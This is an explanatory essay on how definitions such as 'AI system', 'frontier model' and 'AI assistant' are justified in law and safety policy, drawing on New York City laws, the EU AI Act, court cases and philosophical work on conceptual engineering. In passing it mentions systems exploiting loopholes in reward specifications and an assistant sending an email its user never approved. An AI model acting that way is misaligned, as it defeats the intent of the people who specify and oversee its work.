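# How definitions such as "frontier model" and "autonomous agent" are justified in AI law and safety policy

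## What a legal definition does and why some are disputed

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and AI companies' own safety policies attach duties to categories such as "AI system", "frontier model" (a label for the most advanced general-purpose models) and "autonomous agent" (roughly, an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts through tools). A legal definition is the clause that states what such a term covers in a given text. Lawmakers, companies and researchers dispute many of these clauses, often over more than wording. An early example comes from New York City.

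In December 2017 the New York City Council voted 47 to 0 to set up a task force on the "automated decision systems" used by city agencies. The phrase covers predictive policing software, fraud detection and the algorithms that match pupils to schools. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history from the AI Now Institute, traces the bill to a draft that would have required agencies to publish their source code. Negotiations removed every disclosure requirement and left only the task force, which had 18 months to recommend, among other things, criteria for choosing which systems needed oversight. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018, and the mayor announced the task force's members that May.

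The statute defined automated decision systems broadly, as "computerized implementations of algorithms", including machine learning, that serve "to make or assist in making decisions". The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gives the example of an employee who uses a spreadsheet formula to add up figures. On a literal reading of the definition, that employee is conceivably using an automated decision system.

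The definition was an initial priority for the task force in summer 2018 and, by Richardson's account, its main business through the following autumn and winter. In April 2019 the chairs told a Council hearing that the group still had no consensus. Some members wanted to keep the wording broad because a narrower definition could exclude relevant tools from review. Others feared that the city would waste its attention on trivial tools and that recommendations that broad would be impossible to carry out. The group considered alternatives for months and agreed on none. Its report kept the statutory wording and proposed that a new city office write guidelines for ranking systems by priority, which agencies would use to identify their own highest-priority systems. The guidelines would cover features such as personal data, machine learning and the possible effect on someone's liberty or finances.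 This allowed the group to finish its report but left the disagreement mostly unresolved, since members also differed over how specific the ranking criteria should be.

Accounts differ on how much of the trouble came from the definition. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, writes that the task force got stuck on its terms and ended up only defining which systems should be subject to oversight. This is too harsh, because the task force's report also covers public inquiries, agency staffing and checks for disproportionate impact on protected groups. O'Shaughnessy also attributes to the task force a definition that the Council had written. Richardson puts more weight on the city's reluctance to show members the systems in use. Some members thought the definition was so broad that it was hard to pick out examples at all. The task force therefore had no agreed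 definition to help it find cases, and for most of its term it had no cases to test one on. It eventually reviewed four, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments.

### What a definition does in a rule

A rule that puts a duty on "providers of AI systems" cannot be applied until someone can say which things are AI systems and who provides them. The definition settles this, at least in clear cases, and a different definition can shift the duty from one company to another. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, point out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, attaches different duties to AI models and AI systems. They propose to define the model as the architecture and the trained parameters (the numbers that a model acquires in training), and the system as the model plus further components, such as the interface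 that handles inputs and outputs. This distinction can affect who is held responsible for harmful output. A Chinese court, for example, convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the developer of the underlying model because components outside the model had elicited the output.

Companies also need a definition to know, before they act, whether a duty applies to them. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, when companies don't know this, cautious ones do more than the law requires, others break the law by accident and face penalties, and the public pays for the litigation and gets less protection.

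Within its own text, a statutory definition is binding and overrides any other meaning of the word, so a judge or official who thinks the definition silly generally has to apply it anyway. In a mild example, the New York task force found the statutory wording "difficult to work with as a practical matter" but used it throughout its report.

A definition's legal force depends on who issued it and in what form. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a rule that an agency issues under powers granted by a statute, and it can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. Regulations are easier to revise than statutes, but statutes have more democratic legitimacy and better withstand legal challenges. In guidance, an authority explains how it interprets the law, but courts are usually free to interpret the law differently.

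New York's law on hiring software has all of these layers. The statute, the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, defines an "automated employment decision tool". The regulation, the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, makes part of that definition more precise. The guidance is a list of frequently asked questions, posted with the statute and the rule on the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The definition matters because an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and employees or candidates have received certain notices.

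A company policy is not part of this order. An AI developer that defines its own risk levels in a safety framework is making a commitment, but it can generally rewrite the framework later unless a law or contract makes the commitment enforceable.

### Kinds of definition

Some definitions report usage, as a dictionary does. For example, O'Shaughnessy writes that researchers call techniques for inferring patterns from large data sets "machine learning", while policy documents often call the same techniques "AI". This is a claim about how people use the terms, so someone could check it and find it false.

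A stipulative definition sets what a term means in a particular text. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have regulated "covered models". The phrase had no ordinary meaning, so the drafters could hardly define it incorrectly, though they could still choose a poor definition. When a phrase is familiar, readers may also mistake its stipulated meaning for a description of ordinary usage. Many people associate "artificial intelligence" with superhuman machines, so a statute that applies the term to old statistical methods will look mistaken to them even though it is legally valid.

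Other definitions sharpen a vague term, one whose ordinary meaning leaves borderline cases unsettled. Local Law 144 applies to tools whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The department's rule defines this phrase by listing situations. The first, as quoted in the National Law Review, is to rely solely on a score, ranking or other simplified output, "with no other factors considered". An employer who sorts applicants by score and reads nothing else is clearly covered. The department had some freedom over where to draw the line in borderline cases, but not in clear ones, and a rule that excluded this employer would have contradicted the statute.

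An operational definition states the measurement or check used to decide whether a term applies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, used one as a stopgap, applying certain reporting duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A single clause can combine more than one kind of definition. SB 1047 stipulated what "covered model" meant, partly by a count of operations.

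### Coverage, misfit and proxies

The extension of a definition is everything it covers, and one word can change it. O'Shaughnessy notes that an EU draft added "content" to an older list of outputs ("predictions, recommendations, or decisions"), which removed doubt about whether the definition covered systems that generate pictures.

Drafters often try to define what a term covers by necessary and sufficient conditions, which everything covered meets and nothing else does. New York's next attempt came close to this form. The New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* requires agencies to report their "algorithmic tools" every year. *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (New York City Office of Technology & Innovation, 2026) breaks the statutory definition into three criteria. The tool must use machine learning or a similar method of data analysis, it must make decisions or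 assist in making them, and those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or other interests. Each criterion is necessary, and a tool that meets all three must be reported. Some thresholds are sufficient but not necessary. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model with a large enough training run belongs to the class with "systemic risk", but a model below the threshold can enter that class by other routes.

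A definition is over-inclusive when it covers things the rule has no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it omits things the rule has reason to cover. Both judgments depend on the rule's purpose, so they can't be made from the wording alone. The summation formula looks like over-inclusion if Local Law 49 was meant to catch tools that steer important decisions about people. But simple methods can also do harm. In 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive school grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. O'Shaughnessy reports that the algorithm relied on decades-old statistics, raised the same worries about bias as far more complex systems, and led to the resignation of senior civil servants. A law against unfair automated decisions would have missed this algorithm if it covered only deep learning, the technique behind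 most recent advances in AI.

To keep out trivial cases, Local Law 35 excludes some tools by name, including calculators, spellcheck tools and spreadsheets. But an agency could use a spreadsheet to score families for housing help. The exclusion is for tools "used for basic computerized processes", so one official might decide that this spreadsheet does more than that and belongs in the annual report, while another might decide that it is excluded because the list names spreadsheets. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, proposed a more careful approach in its published recommendations to the task force. Agencies could exclude things like "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae" from the procedures, but they would have to record each exclusion in a public archive and explain it.

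For 2025, 19 of the 58 participating agencies reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 a year earlier. These figures are weak evidence about the definition because the city relies on agencies to report their own tools (City & State New York, 2026, covering a report by the state comptroller). An agency that lists no tools may have none, or it may read the definition narrowly.

The feature that matters is often hard to observe, so drafters use a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for it. In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, and the rules usually apply to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers in the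 format that computers use for fractions). By a common rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and regulators can verify it with some confidence, which explains its appeal as a legal threshold. Its weakness, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, is that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Either proxy can be inaccurate. When developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, for example, a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it was written to cover.

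### Three disputes under one heading

Part of the argument in New York was about what terms mean. The task force could not always say what counts as a "decision", since a tool may feed into one step of a long sequence, and it found no industry standard for "automated decision system". Evidence of how administrators and engineers use these terms would help clarify their meaning.

It would not help much in deciding what the city should oversee. The relevant evidence for that decision is about harm, cost and what inspectors can manage. Someone can agree that no engineer would call a summation formula artificial intelligence and still want it covered when it determines whether a family gets a benefit. A non-governmental member of the task force, quoted by MuckRock, made a similar argument, saying that spreadsheets and other multi-purpose technologies could qualify and that the context and purpose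 of their use should be critical. O'Shaughnessy also prefers to start with a broad scope, and would narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms peculiar to certain complex algorithms.

The Council had written the definition in Local Law 49, and the task force could only advise, so even a conclusive argument about spreadsheets would not have given any official the authority to amend the law. Task force members also argued at length over what the proposed city office could lawfully do, especially whether it should have enforcement powers.

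People move between these disputes without noticing. Someone who says "That isn't really AI" seems to be talking about what the term means, but is often arguing that the law should cover less. Replying "The statute defines it that way" settles which definition has legal authority, but leaves open whether the statute covers the right things.

Anyone who defends a definition therefore has to say what kind of claim it makes, because a report of how people use a term needs evidence of that usage and a stipulation does not. They have to show what the definition covers, including hard cases, and why that coverage fits the reason for the rule better than the available alternatives do, counting both the cases it wrongly includes and those it wrongly leaves out. If the definition relies on a proxy, they have to explain why the proxy tracks the feature that matters and how long it will continue to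 do so. The people who must obey the rule should be able to tell in advance whether it applies to them, and whoever set the definition must have had the authority to do so. Local Law 49 clearly meets the authority requirement, since an elected council approved it without a dissenting vote. Its defenders also had a serious argument on coverage, because a narrow wording leaves out simple tools that cause harm. The law does worst on notice, because a city employee with a spreadsheet had no reliable way to tell whether the definition applied to her.

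## Defining a term by how people use it

One way to defend a definition is to show that it matches what people already mean by the word. Philosophers call this method conceptual analysis. The analyst collects examples of how competent speakers use a term, proposes conditions that seem to fit them, and tests the conditions against further cases. If the conditions get a clear case wrong, the analyst revises them. In borderline cases speakers hesitate or disagree, so conditions that give a firm answer there go beyond what usage supports.

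Sun and colleagues reasoned in this way about the word "model". Standards documents often describe a model as a representation of something, as a weather model represents the atmosphere. A language model fits this description after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text in a large collection. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant, after which it produces much less offensive language than the collection contains. This makes it a worse representation of that text, but people in the field still call it a model. In current usage, therefore, a model doesn't have to represent something. Sun and colleagues dropped that requirement and described a model by its role, as the part of a system that holds the system's knowledge or does its reasoning.

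### Ordinary meaning in court

Courts do something similar when a statute leaves a word undefined. Under the ordinary-meaning rule, judges give the word its everyday meaning unless the context points to a technical one. The Court of Justice of the European Union also starts from a word's usual meaning in everyday language, but considers the context and the purposes of the law as well. The rule matters even when a statute defines a term, because judges still have to interpret the words in the definition.

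The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). A man had been convicted of transporting a stolen aeroplane across state lines under a federal statute that covered stolen "motor vehicles". The statute defined the term as cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits that wording, but the Court reversed the conviction because in everyday speech "vehicle" suggests something that moves on land. Justice Holmes wrote that the law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". Congress added aircraft to the statute in 1945.

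The main argument for the rule is fair notice, because people read a law using the meanings they already know. The other argument is that when judges follow common usage, both sides of a dispute can predict the result, and judges have less room to substitute their own view of what the law should cover. In AI law, the notice argument is much stronger for an employer who buys hiring software than for a large developer, whose lawyers and engineers can look up a technical meaning.

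### How "AI system" reached the EU AI Act

The European legal definition of "AI system" grew out of a textbook rather than everyday speech. Sun and colleagues traced its wording to the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe agents that perceive an environment and act on it. In 2019 an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adapted that description. Under the OECD's recommendation of the same year, an AI system was a machine-based system that worked towards "human-defined objectives" and whose outputs, such as predictions or decisions, could affect a physical or virtual environment. The system could have varying levels of autonomy.

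The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act kept the human-defined objectives and added a list of techniques. Software counted as AI if its developers had used machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or statistical, search and optimisation methods. Glauner (2021), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that the proposal would classify any program that calculates a mean as AI, because calculating a mean is a statistical method. This is a good objection from usage, since hardly anyone would call a program AI because it calculates a mean.

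The final Act dropped the list. Its Article 3(1) closely follows a revised OECD definition, which the OECD explained in a memorandum of 2024 and had itself drafted with the EU's negotiations in view. The revision replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones and introduced the verb "infers", which now carries most of the weight. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines that divide the definition into seven elements:

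1. The system is machine-based.
2. Its design allows it to operate with some level of autonomy, which can vary.
3. It may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.
4. It has objectives, whether explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. Its outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments.

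The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has final authority. According to a law firm's note on the legal directory Legal 500, they also call for assessing each system's architecture and function case by case, so the seven elements should not serve as a mechanical checklist.

### A calculator, a spreadsheet and a chess program

A pocket calculator easily meets most elements of the definition. It is a machine, its objective is to return the right answer, and the definition does not require it to adapt. Its output is a number, which counts as content on a broad reading and can influence what the user does next.

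Requiring autonomy also excludes very little. Weitzel, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks a computer for a full-screen picture of a dog. The computer sets about two million pixels without the user's instructions on any of them. If this counts as a level of autonomy, a calculator that carries digits on its own probably has some too.

So the answer depends on what counts as inference. In everyday English, to infer is to reach a conclusion by reasoning. People disagree about whether any machine does that, so this sense might cover no computers. In AI research, a system infers when it applies its rules or learned correlations to an input and derives something new. For example, a system that has learned that 80% of sunny days are followed by another sunny day can infer tomorrow's likely weather from today's. But Weitzel points out that a chart for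 converting cups to litres also derives new information from an input. The technical sense therefore covers nearly all computers.

The recitals, the Act's explanatory preamble, are meant to narrow the word. They describe inference as something that "transcends basic data processing", and they exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, such as the calculator. Weitzel considers the distinction incoherent, because Alan Turing showed that a machine limited to reading and changing symbols on a tape can carry out any computation. On this view, even the largest language model only does a great deal of basic data processing. However, Turing's result shows only that each step of a computation can be simple. People still routinely distinguish programs by how the steps fit together and where the rules came from.

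A spreadsheet that adds up a column is in the same position as the calculator, and the guidelines list standard spreadsheet software without AI features as basic data processing. But the same spreadsheet can fit a line to past sales and extend it to next month. This is a prediction from a pattern in data, and machine learning textbooks teach the method in their early chapters. The guidelines also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, though they acknowledge that some of these technically use machine learning, so the sales forecast is probably outside the definition. If an analyst keeps adding variables until the spreadsheet scores tenants on forty characteristics, neither usage nor the guidelines identify when it becomes AI.

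The chess program is the most awkward of the three. Computer scientists have treated chess as a problem for AI since the 1950s, and many people would give Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, as an example of AI. Yet the guidelines exclude a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by rules of thumb, without learning from data. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, falls within the definition. People who played both would probably call both AI. The exclusion also fits poorly with the recitals, which list logic- and knowledge-based approaches, alongside machine learning, as techniques that enable inference.

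Judged only by how people use the term, the guidelines are wrong to leave out the older kind of chess program. There may still be a good reason to leave it out, based on the law's purpose. Weitzel argues that a law aimed at powerful systems loses little by ignoring those that run only on logical rules, because they haven't shown the same capacity as systems that learn.

### Two reviews of existing definitions

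Weitzel collected 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Thirty-two of them did not define AI, so he analyzed the wording of the other 68. He coded the words by hand and grouped them by theme. Autonomy or decision-making appears in 54 texts, learning or adaptation in 46, some kind of output in 42, resemblance to humans in 36 and inference in 31.

His best-known finding is that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator, and elsewhere in the article he says the same of a sundial. Such devices qualify because the definitions rely on general words that exclude very little. Some definitions require a "machine", which includes a lever. Others require an "engineered" system, which includes a sundial because people design sundials on astronomical principles. A sundial also infers, in the broad sense, because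 it converts the angle of the sun into the time of day.

The figure of a quarter is best treated as approximate. A definition limited to software or computers could cover the calculator but not the sundial, so the share of definitions that cover each device should differ. Weitzel assembled his sample from news reports, tracking services, law firms' alerts and similar sources, and he doesn't claim that it is comprehensive. The sundial qualifies only if one reads every phrase as broadly as a dictionary permits. A court that followed *McBoyle* would be unlikely to do that, but a company deciding whether to comply can't rely on it.

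He applies the same test to Article 3(1) and concludes that it covers Microsoft Word and the video game Minecraft. Word is a more convincing example than the sundial because it uses a statistical model to predict how a sentence will end, and engineers would readily call that component AI.

Sun and colleagues asked a narrower question, how an AI model differs from an AI system. They screened 896 academic records, kept 37, and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Most of the official definitions derive from the textbook and the OECD.

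Their shared origins make these definitions weaker evidence of usage. When dozens of institutions copy a phrase from the same source, their agreement shows that the phrase is influential, but it is weak evidence of what speakers independently mean by it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that copying may have inflated their count of distinct definitions, and that their systematic search covered only material in English.

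Copying definitions also spread confusion about what "model" means. The OECD's 2019 report treated a model as a representation of the environment. Its 2022 report kept that description in the text, but its diagram put the model where the system's decision-making logic had been. The 2024 memorandum used "model" in several senses and noted that interpretations differ. This ambiguity does little harm in a non-binding document, but duties under the EU AI Act depend on the distinction between a model and a system.

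### A definition on two levels

Sun and colleagues respond by giving "model" and "system" two definitions each. The conceptual definition explains what kind of thing a model or system is, and the operational definition lets an official classify actual components. Under the conceptual definitions, a model makes inferences from inputs and forms the core of a system, while a system takes inputs from an environment and produces outputs that influence it.

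To reach the operational definition, they took three conditions from the OECD's description of a model. A part of a system belongs to the model if it is a core component for making inferences, if its parameters change during training, and if they usually stay fixed afterwards. They then tried these conditions on the parts of a typical chatbot:

- The trained parameters meet all three conditions.
- The user's question fails, and so does the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer supplies with every conversation.
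- A database that the chatbot consults fails, because it contains data and no trained parameters.
- A filter that screens inputs or outputs can qualify only if its developers trained it.
- Small sets of extra parameters that developers attach to a model in later training qualify.

These results allowed a simpler test, under which a model is the trained parameters that form a component of the system. Parameters can't compute anything without the architecture, which specifies how to apply them, so the final definition includes both. It applies only to systems based on neural networks, and the broader conceptual definition is meant to guide revisions when the technology changes.

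They tried the definitions on AlienChat, a companion chatbot whose two developers were convicted by a Shanghai court. The app had 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of them paying, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). The court examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene. It sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to a year and a half, according to Yicai Global's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*.

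The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content came with the language model, which another company had made. The court pointed to the defendants' system prompts, safety settings and app design. The proposed definitions treat all of these as part of the system rather than the model, which is consistent with where the court placed the fault.

But the court reached its conclusion without the definitions, and they don't settle the appeal. On appeal, the developers say they changed the system to make conversations livelier and more emotional, and the dispute is over how far their prompts caused the obscene output. As of January 2026, the hearing was adjourned pending expert opinions. A clear boundary could help the experts, who might run the same model with and without the developers' prompts and compare the results. They would still have to make that comparison, because a definition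 can't establish what caused the output.

### Where usage gives no answer

This method works only when usage is settled, which it isn't for new terms. "Foundation model" dates from 2021, and by 2024 the EU had written a related term, "general-purpose AI model", into law. Early users of such terms are mostly researchers, drafters and companies with an interest in the rules. Even the companies use terms inconsistently. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product around the model.

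Older terms can have too many settled uses. Krafft and colleagues (2019), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, surveyed AI researchers and reviewed policy documents. The researchers preferred definitions based on technical function, whereas the policy documents tended to compare machines with human thinking and behaviour. This difference has narrowed as the OECD's functional wording has spread through official texts, but 36 of Weitzel's hundred texts still refer to human-like qualities.

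The same split affects individual words inside a definition. In everyday speech a prediction is about the future, but AI researchers also use the word for an estimate of anything unknown, such as the missing part of a damaged image. A manager whose software estimates how skilled today's applicants are could sincerely believe that it predicts nothing, while an engineer would say that it does. An analyst can describe both usages accurately but needs some further reason to choose between them, such as whom the law addresses.

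Even if everyone agreed on how a term is currently used, a case could turn up that nobody had considered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture" in 1945, and argued that most empirical concepts have it, however carefully we define them. He imagined a creature that resembles a cat in every way and then grows to a gigantic size. We can't tell from our past use of "cat" whether the word applies, because we never had to decide. Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which we can reduce by drawing a sharper line through cases we already know about.

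The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to statutes in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a rule bans vehicles from a park, a car is clearly a vehicle, but the word alone doesn't settle whether roller skates or a motorized toy car count. Hart concluded that an official has to choose in such cases, with the rule's aims in view. Conceptual analysis can't settle these cases, though it can show where the clear ones end.

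AI produces cases of this kind quickly. Weitzel describes a Google project in which a program repeatedly asked a language model to write code for a mathematical puzzle, tested the code, and asked again until the result beat the best known solution. Suppose that a language model writes a simple tax calculator in the same way. The calculator contains no trained parameters, and it may match, line for line, one that a person wrote. The recitals exclude systems based on rules defined only by people, and people did not define this calculator's rules. Read literally, the exclusion covers the calculator that a person wrote but not an identical one written by the model. Most speakers would call neither of them AI, but the drafters assumed that people write programs when they worded the exclusion to express that judgement.

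### How far usage limits the legislator

Legislators can usually ignore usage and define a term however they like, but judges sometimes let its ordinary meaning back in. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under a law on chemical weapons because she spread irritant chemicals on a rival's doorknob, among other places, and caused a minor burn. The statutory definition, read literally, covered what she did. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily call those chemicals a chemical weapon. The Court also relied on its reluctance to let federal law take over local crimes, and Justice Scalia objected that the definition was perfectly clear. The case shows that a drafter who stretches a familiar word takes a legal risk as well as confusing readers, but it doesn't establish that usage overrides a definition whenever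 the two conflict.

Sun and colleagues have similar concerns and recommend that laws keep technical terms close to their technical use. If a law needs to reach further, they say, its drafters should add the extra cases openly, and coin a new term if no existing one fits. For example, a law that targets systems with a large effect on society could cover recommendation software that has no identifiable AI model by naming that software in a separate provision, without changing the meaning of "model". This advice is hard to follow because Sun and colleagues also concede that the technical usage is ambiguous and that their own boundary may look arbitrary. Where speakers disagree about a term, Sun and colleagues are choosing a concept for the purpose it will serve, which philosophers call conceptual engineering.

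Their rule still holds for clear cases, where it limits what a law can call "artificial intelligence" more than what the law can regulate. For example, a city can inspect its housing spreadsheets without calling them artificial intelligence.

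## Defining a term by the purpose the category serves

A definition can be functional in two senses. It may say what a thing is for, as when we define a corkscrew as a tool for pulling corks. Or someone may have chosen it because it serves their purpose. For example, an airline that wants to keep weapons out of the cabin could ban every object with a point longer than six centimetres. The rule doesn't mention what any object is for, so it applies equally to a corkscrew and a dagger.

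### What a thing is for

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a long study written mostly by Google researchers, defines an AI assistant by its function. The chapter on definitions, whose lead author is Geoff Keeling, describes an assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. A system's function is roughly what its designers intend it to do, whereas a capability definition would be based on what the system can do.

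They prefer to define the term by function partly because "assistant" already names a human role, and we usually identify roles by their duties. Someone is a sales assistant because her job requires her to recommend products, whether or not she is good at it. A customer might recommend them better without being a sales assistant.

They also want a definition that allows for malfunction. If we define an AI assistant by its capability, as any system that performs tasks in line with its user's expectations, then a system that sends an email its user would never have approved is not an assistant. The functional definition counts it as an assistant that malfunctioned. This is more useful for studying safety, because many harms come from systems that fail in ways nobody expected.

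The email example is a slightly weak objection to capability definitions, because a system can have an ability and still fail occasionally, just as a driver who has one accident can still drive. The objection is stronger for a system that fails regularly. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that can't reliably identify pedestrians. Some definitions of AI would exclude this vehicle because they require the ability to achieve goals, even though its failure makes it dangerous.

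### Whether function suits safety law

A safety law therefore shouldn't cover a product only if it does its job well. Coverage also can't safely depend on what the developer intended the product to do, because the developer could then escape a duty by describing the product narrowly. For example, a company might sell a model as a tool for finding errors in software when the same model can also write working attacks on that software. The intended use is harmless, but the model's ability to write attacks still puts people at risk.

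The EU AI Act relies partly on intention. Whether a system counts as high-risk often depends on its "intended purpose", which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Officials can easily check these materials, but the provider wrote them. The Act compensates by also requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse. It defines general-purpose models by what they can do. Intention would be little help in defining those models, because their developers intend them for almost anything.

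Older safety laws have dealt with the same problem by accepting either test. The US federal definition of a firearm covers a weapon that will fire a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. A jammed pistol therefore qualifies because of its design, and a starting pistol qualifies if someone could easily convert it. A law on AI could similarly cover a system if its developer built it to act without supervision or if tests show that it can. The drawback is that each alternative brings in some harmless systems.

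Gabriel and colleagues wanted to pick out a class of systems that raise similar ethical questions, not to draft a law. Many of those questions concern expectations that developers create and then disappoint, so a definition based on function suits their aim well.

Gabriel and colleagues chose a non-moralised definition of "AI assistant", one that sets no moral conditions. A moralised definition might reserve the name for systems meant to promote the user's well-being. They thought this would require a developed view of how people should design and use assistants, which the field doesn't have yet. People also reasonably disagree about which goals assistants may pursue, and they need a shared term to argue about it. Regulators have a further reason to avoid moral conditions. If a company designed a companion app to keep lonely people online and spending money, the app would not be an assistant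 under the moralised definition, so it would escape any duties the law placed on assistants.

### Choosing a concept for a job

Gabriel and colleagues were also using the second sense of "functional" here. They doubted that "AI assistant" had a settled meaning to analyse, so they asked what it should mean, given their aims. This is conceptual engineering, which Chalmers (2020) describes in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. He notes that conceptual engineers can either repair an old concept or build a new one. Probability is a good example. Mathematicians define it as a function that gives each event a number from 0 to 1, under which the numbers for mutually exclusive events add up. Statisticians use this concept because it works, and they don't test it against what gamblers mean by "chance".

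Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, worked out a version of the method for social categories. She distinguished it from analysing the concept we already have and from investigating what kind of thing our words pick out. Her own name for it was "analytical", but philosophers now usually call it ameliorative analysis. It has three steps:

1. Name the aim that the concept should serve.
2. Ask which distinction would serve that aim.
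3. Draw the line there, even if people don't currently use the word that way.

Haslanger wanted a concept of gender that would help fight injustice. It had to help identify and explain the persistent inequalities between males and females, while allowing for differences of race and class. She argued that social position matters for this purpose, rather than anatomy. She defined a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates in some respect, on the basis of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. She defined men in the same way, with privilege in place of subordination and a male role in place of a female one.

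Under Haslanger's definition, a female person who has never been subordinated in this way is not a woman. This case would refute her if she were describing how people use the word. She accepts the result because she designed the category to identify an injustice, and she hopes that one day nobody will belong to it.

A critic has to show either that the definition serves its aim badly or that the aim is wrong. Jenkins, in *Gender Identity and the Concept of Woman*, objects that Haslanger's definition marginalises trans people. This is the right kind of objection, because marginalising people works against the definition's aim of fighting injustice.

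### Schuett's proposal to drop "AI"

Schuett applies similar reasoning to AI law in a paper he first posted in 2019 and later revised to discuss the European Commission's 2021 proposal. He argues that a law should use "AI" to set its scope only if someone can define the term well enough for legal purposes. He checks existing definitions against a list of legal requirements and finds them far too broad and too vague. He doubts that better drafting would help, because "AI" covers programs with very different risks, such as those that play games and those that diagnose eye disease.

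He proposes instead to start with the risk that a law should reduce and then define its causes, which he sorts into three kinds. The last column of the table gives his examples of harmless things that a definition based on one cause alone would also cover.

| Kind of cause | Example | Risk | Harmless things also covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical approach | Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results | The system exploits loopholes in how its developers specified the reward | Game-playing programs |
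| Application | Facial recognition | Errors that fall more heavily on some groups, and loss of privacy | Few, if the rule targets the risks of that application |
| Capability | Moving physical objects | Injury and damage to property | Vending machines |

Schuett recommends combining these elements. His sample clause applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", a technique in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Suppose the aim is to prevent false accusations by police that result from a system recognising some groups' faces badly. The clause leaves out a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. To decide whether the clause covers a police system, an official needs to know only what the police use it for and how the developer trained it, not whether it is really AI.

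The condition about training fits the aim less well, because a system trained on unlabelled photographs might misidentify the same people. Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow a clause, so combining conditions reduces over-inclusion but increases the risk of under-inclusion. Schuett concedes that no single technique, application or capability accounts for all the relevant risks. A legislator who follows his advice will probably need several clauses, or will have to drop the technical condition where it excludes dangerous systems.

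He also suggests that the law should distinguish between techniques, because a recruiting system based on simple statistics would be less risky than one based on supervised learning. The British exam algorithm of 2020 is evidence against this, since it did serious harm with old statistical methods. The distinction is also hard to draw, because some methods, such as the line-fitting behind the spreadsheet's sales forecast, are both simple statistics and supervised learning.

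Schuett thought the Commission had already largely adopted his approach. He considered the definition of AI in the 2021 proposal an "empty shell", with the substance in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk applications. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but kept a list of applications, so the definition now does more to determine what the Act covers. The list includes ranking job applicants, but the Act may not cover an employer's spreadsheet that ranks them by a simple formula, because the spreadsheet isn't an "AI system". If the aim is to protect applicants, someone should be able to explain why the spreadsheet threatens them less.

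One objection to Schuett is that laws are full of vague terms and courts manage to apply them. He replies that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is close to the extreme. Judges left to define the term would still have to draw the same lines, case by case. He grants that lawyers in common-law countries may find this more acceptable, because they are used to courts developing definitions.

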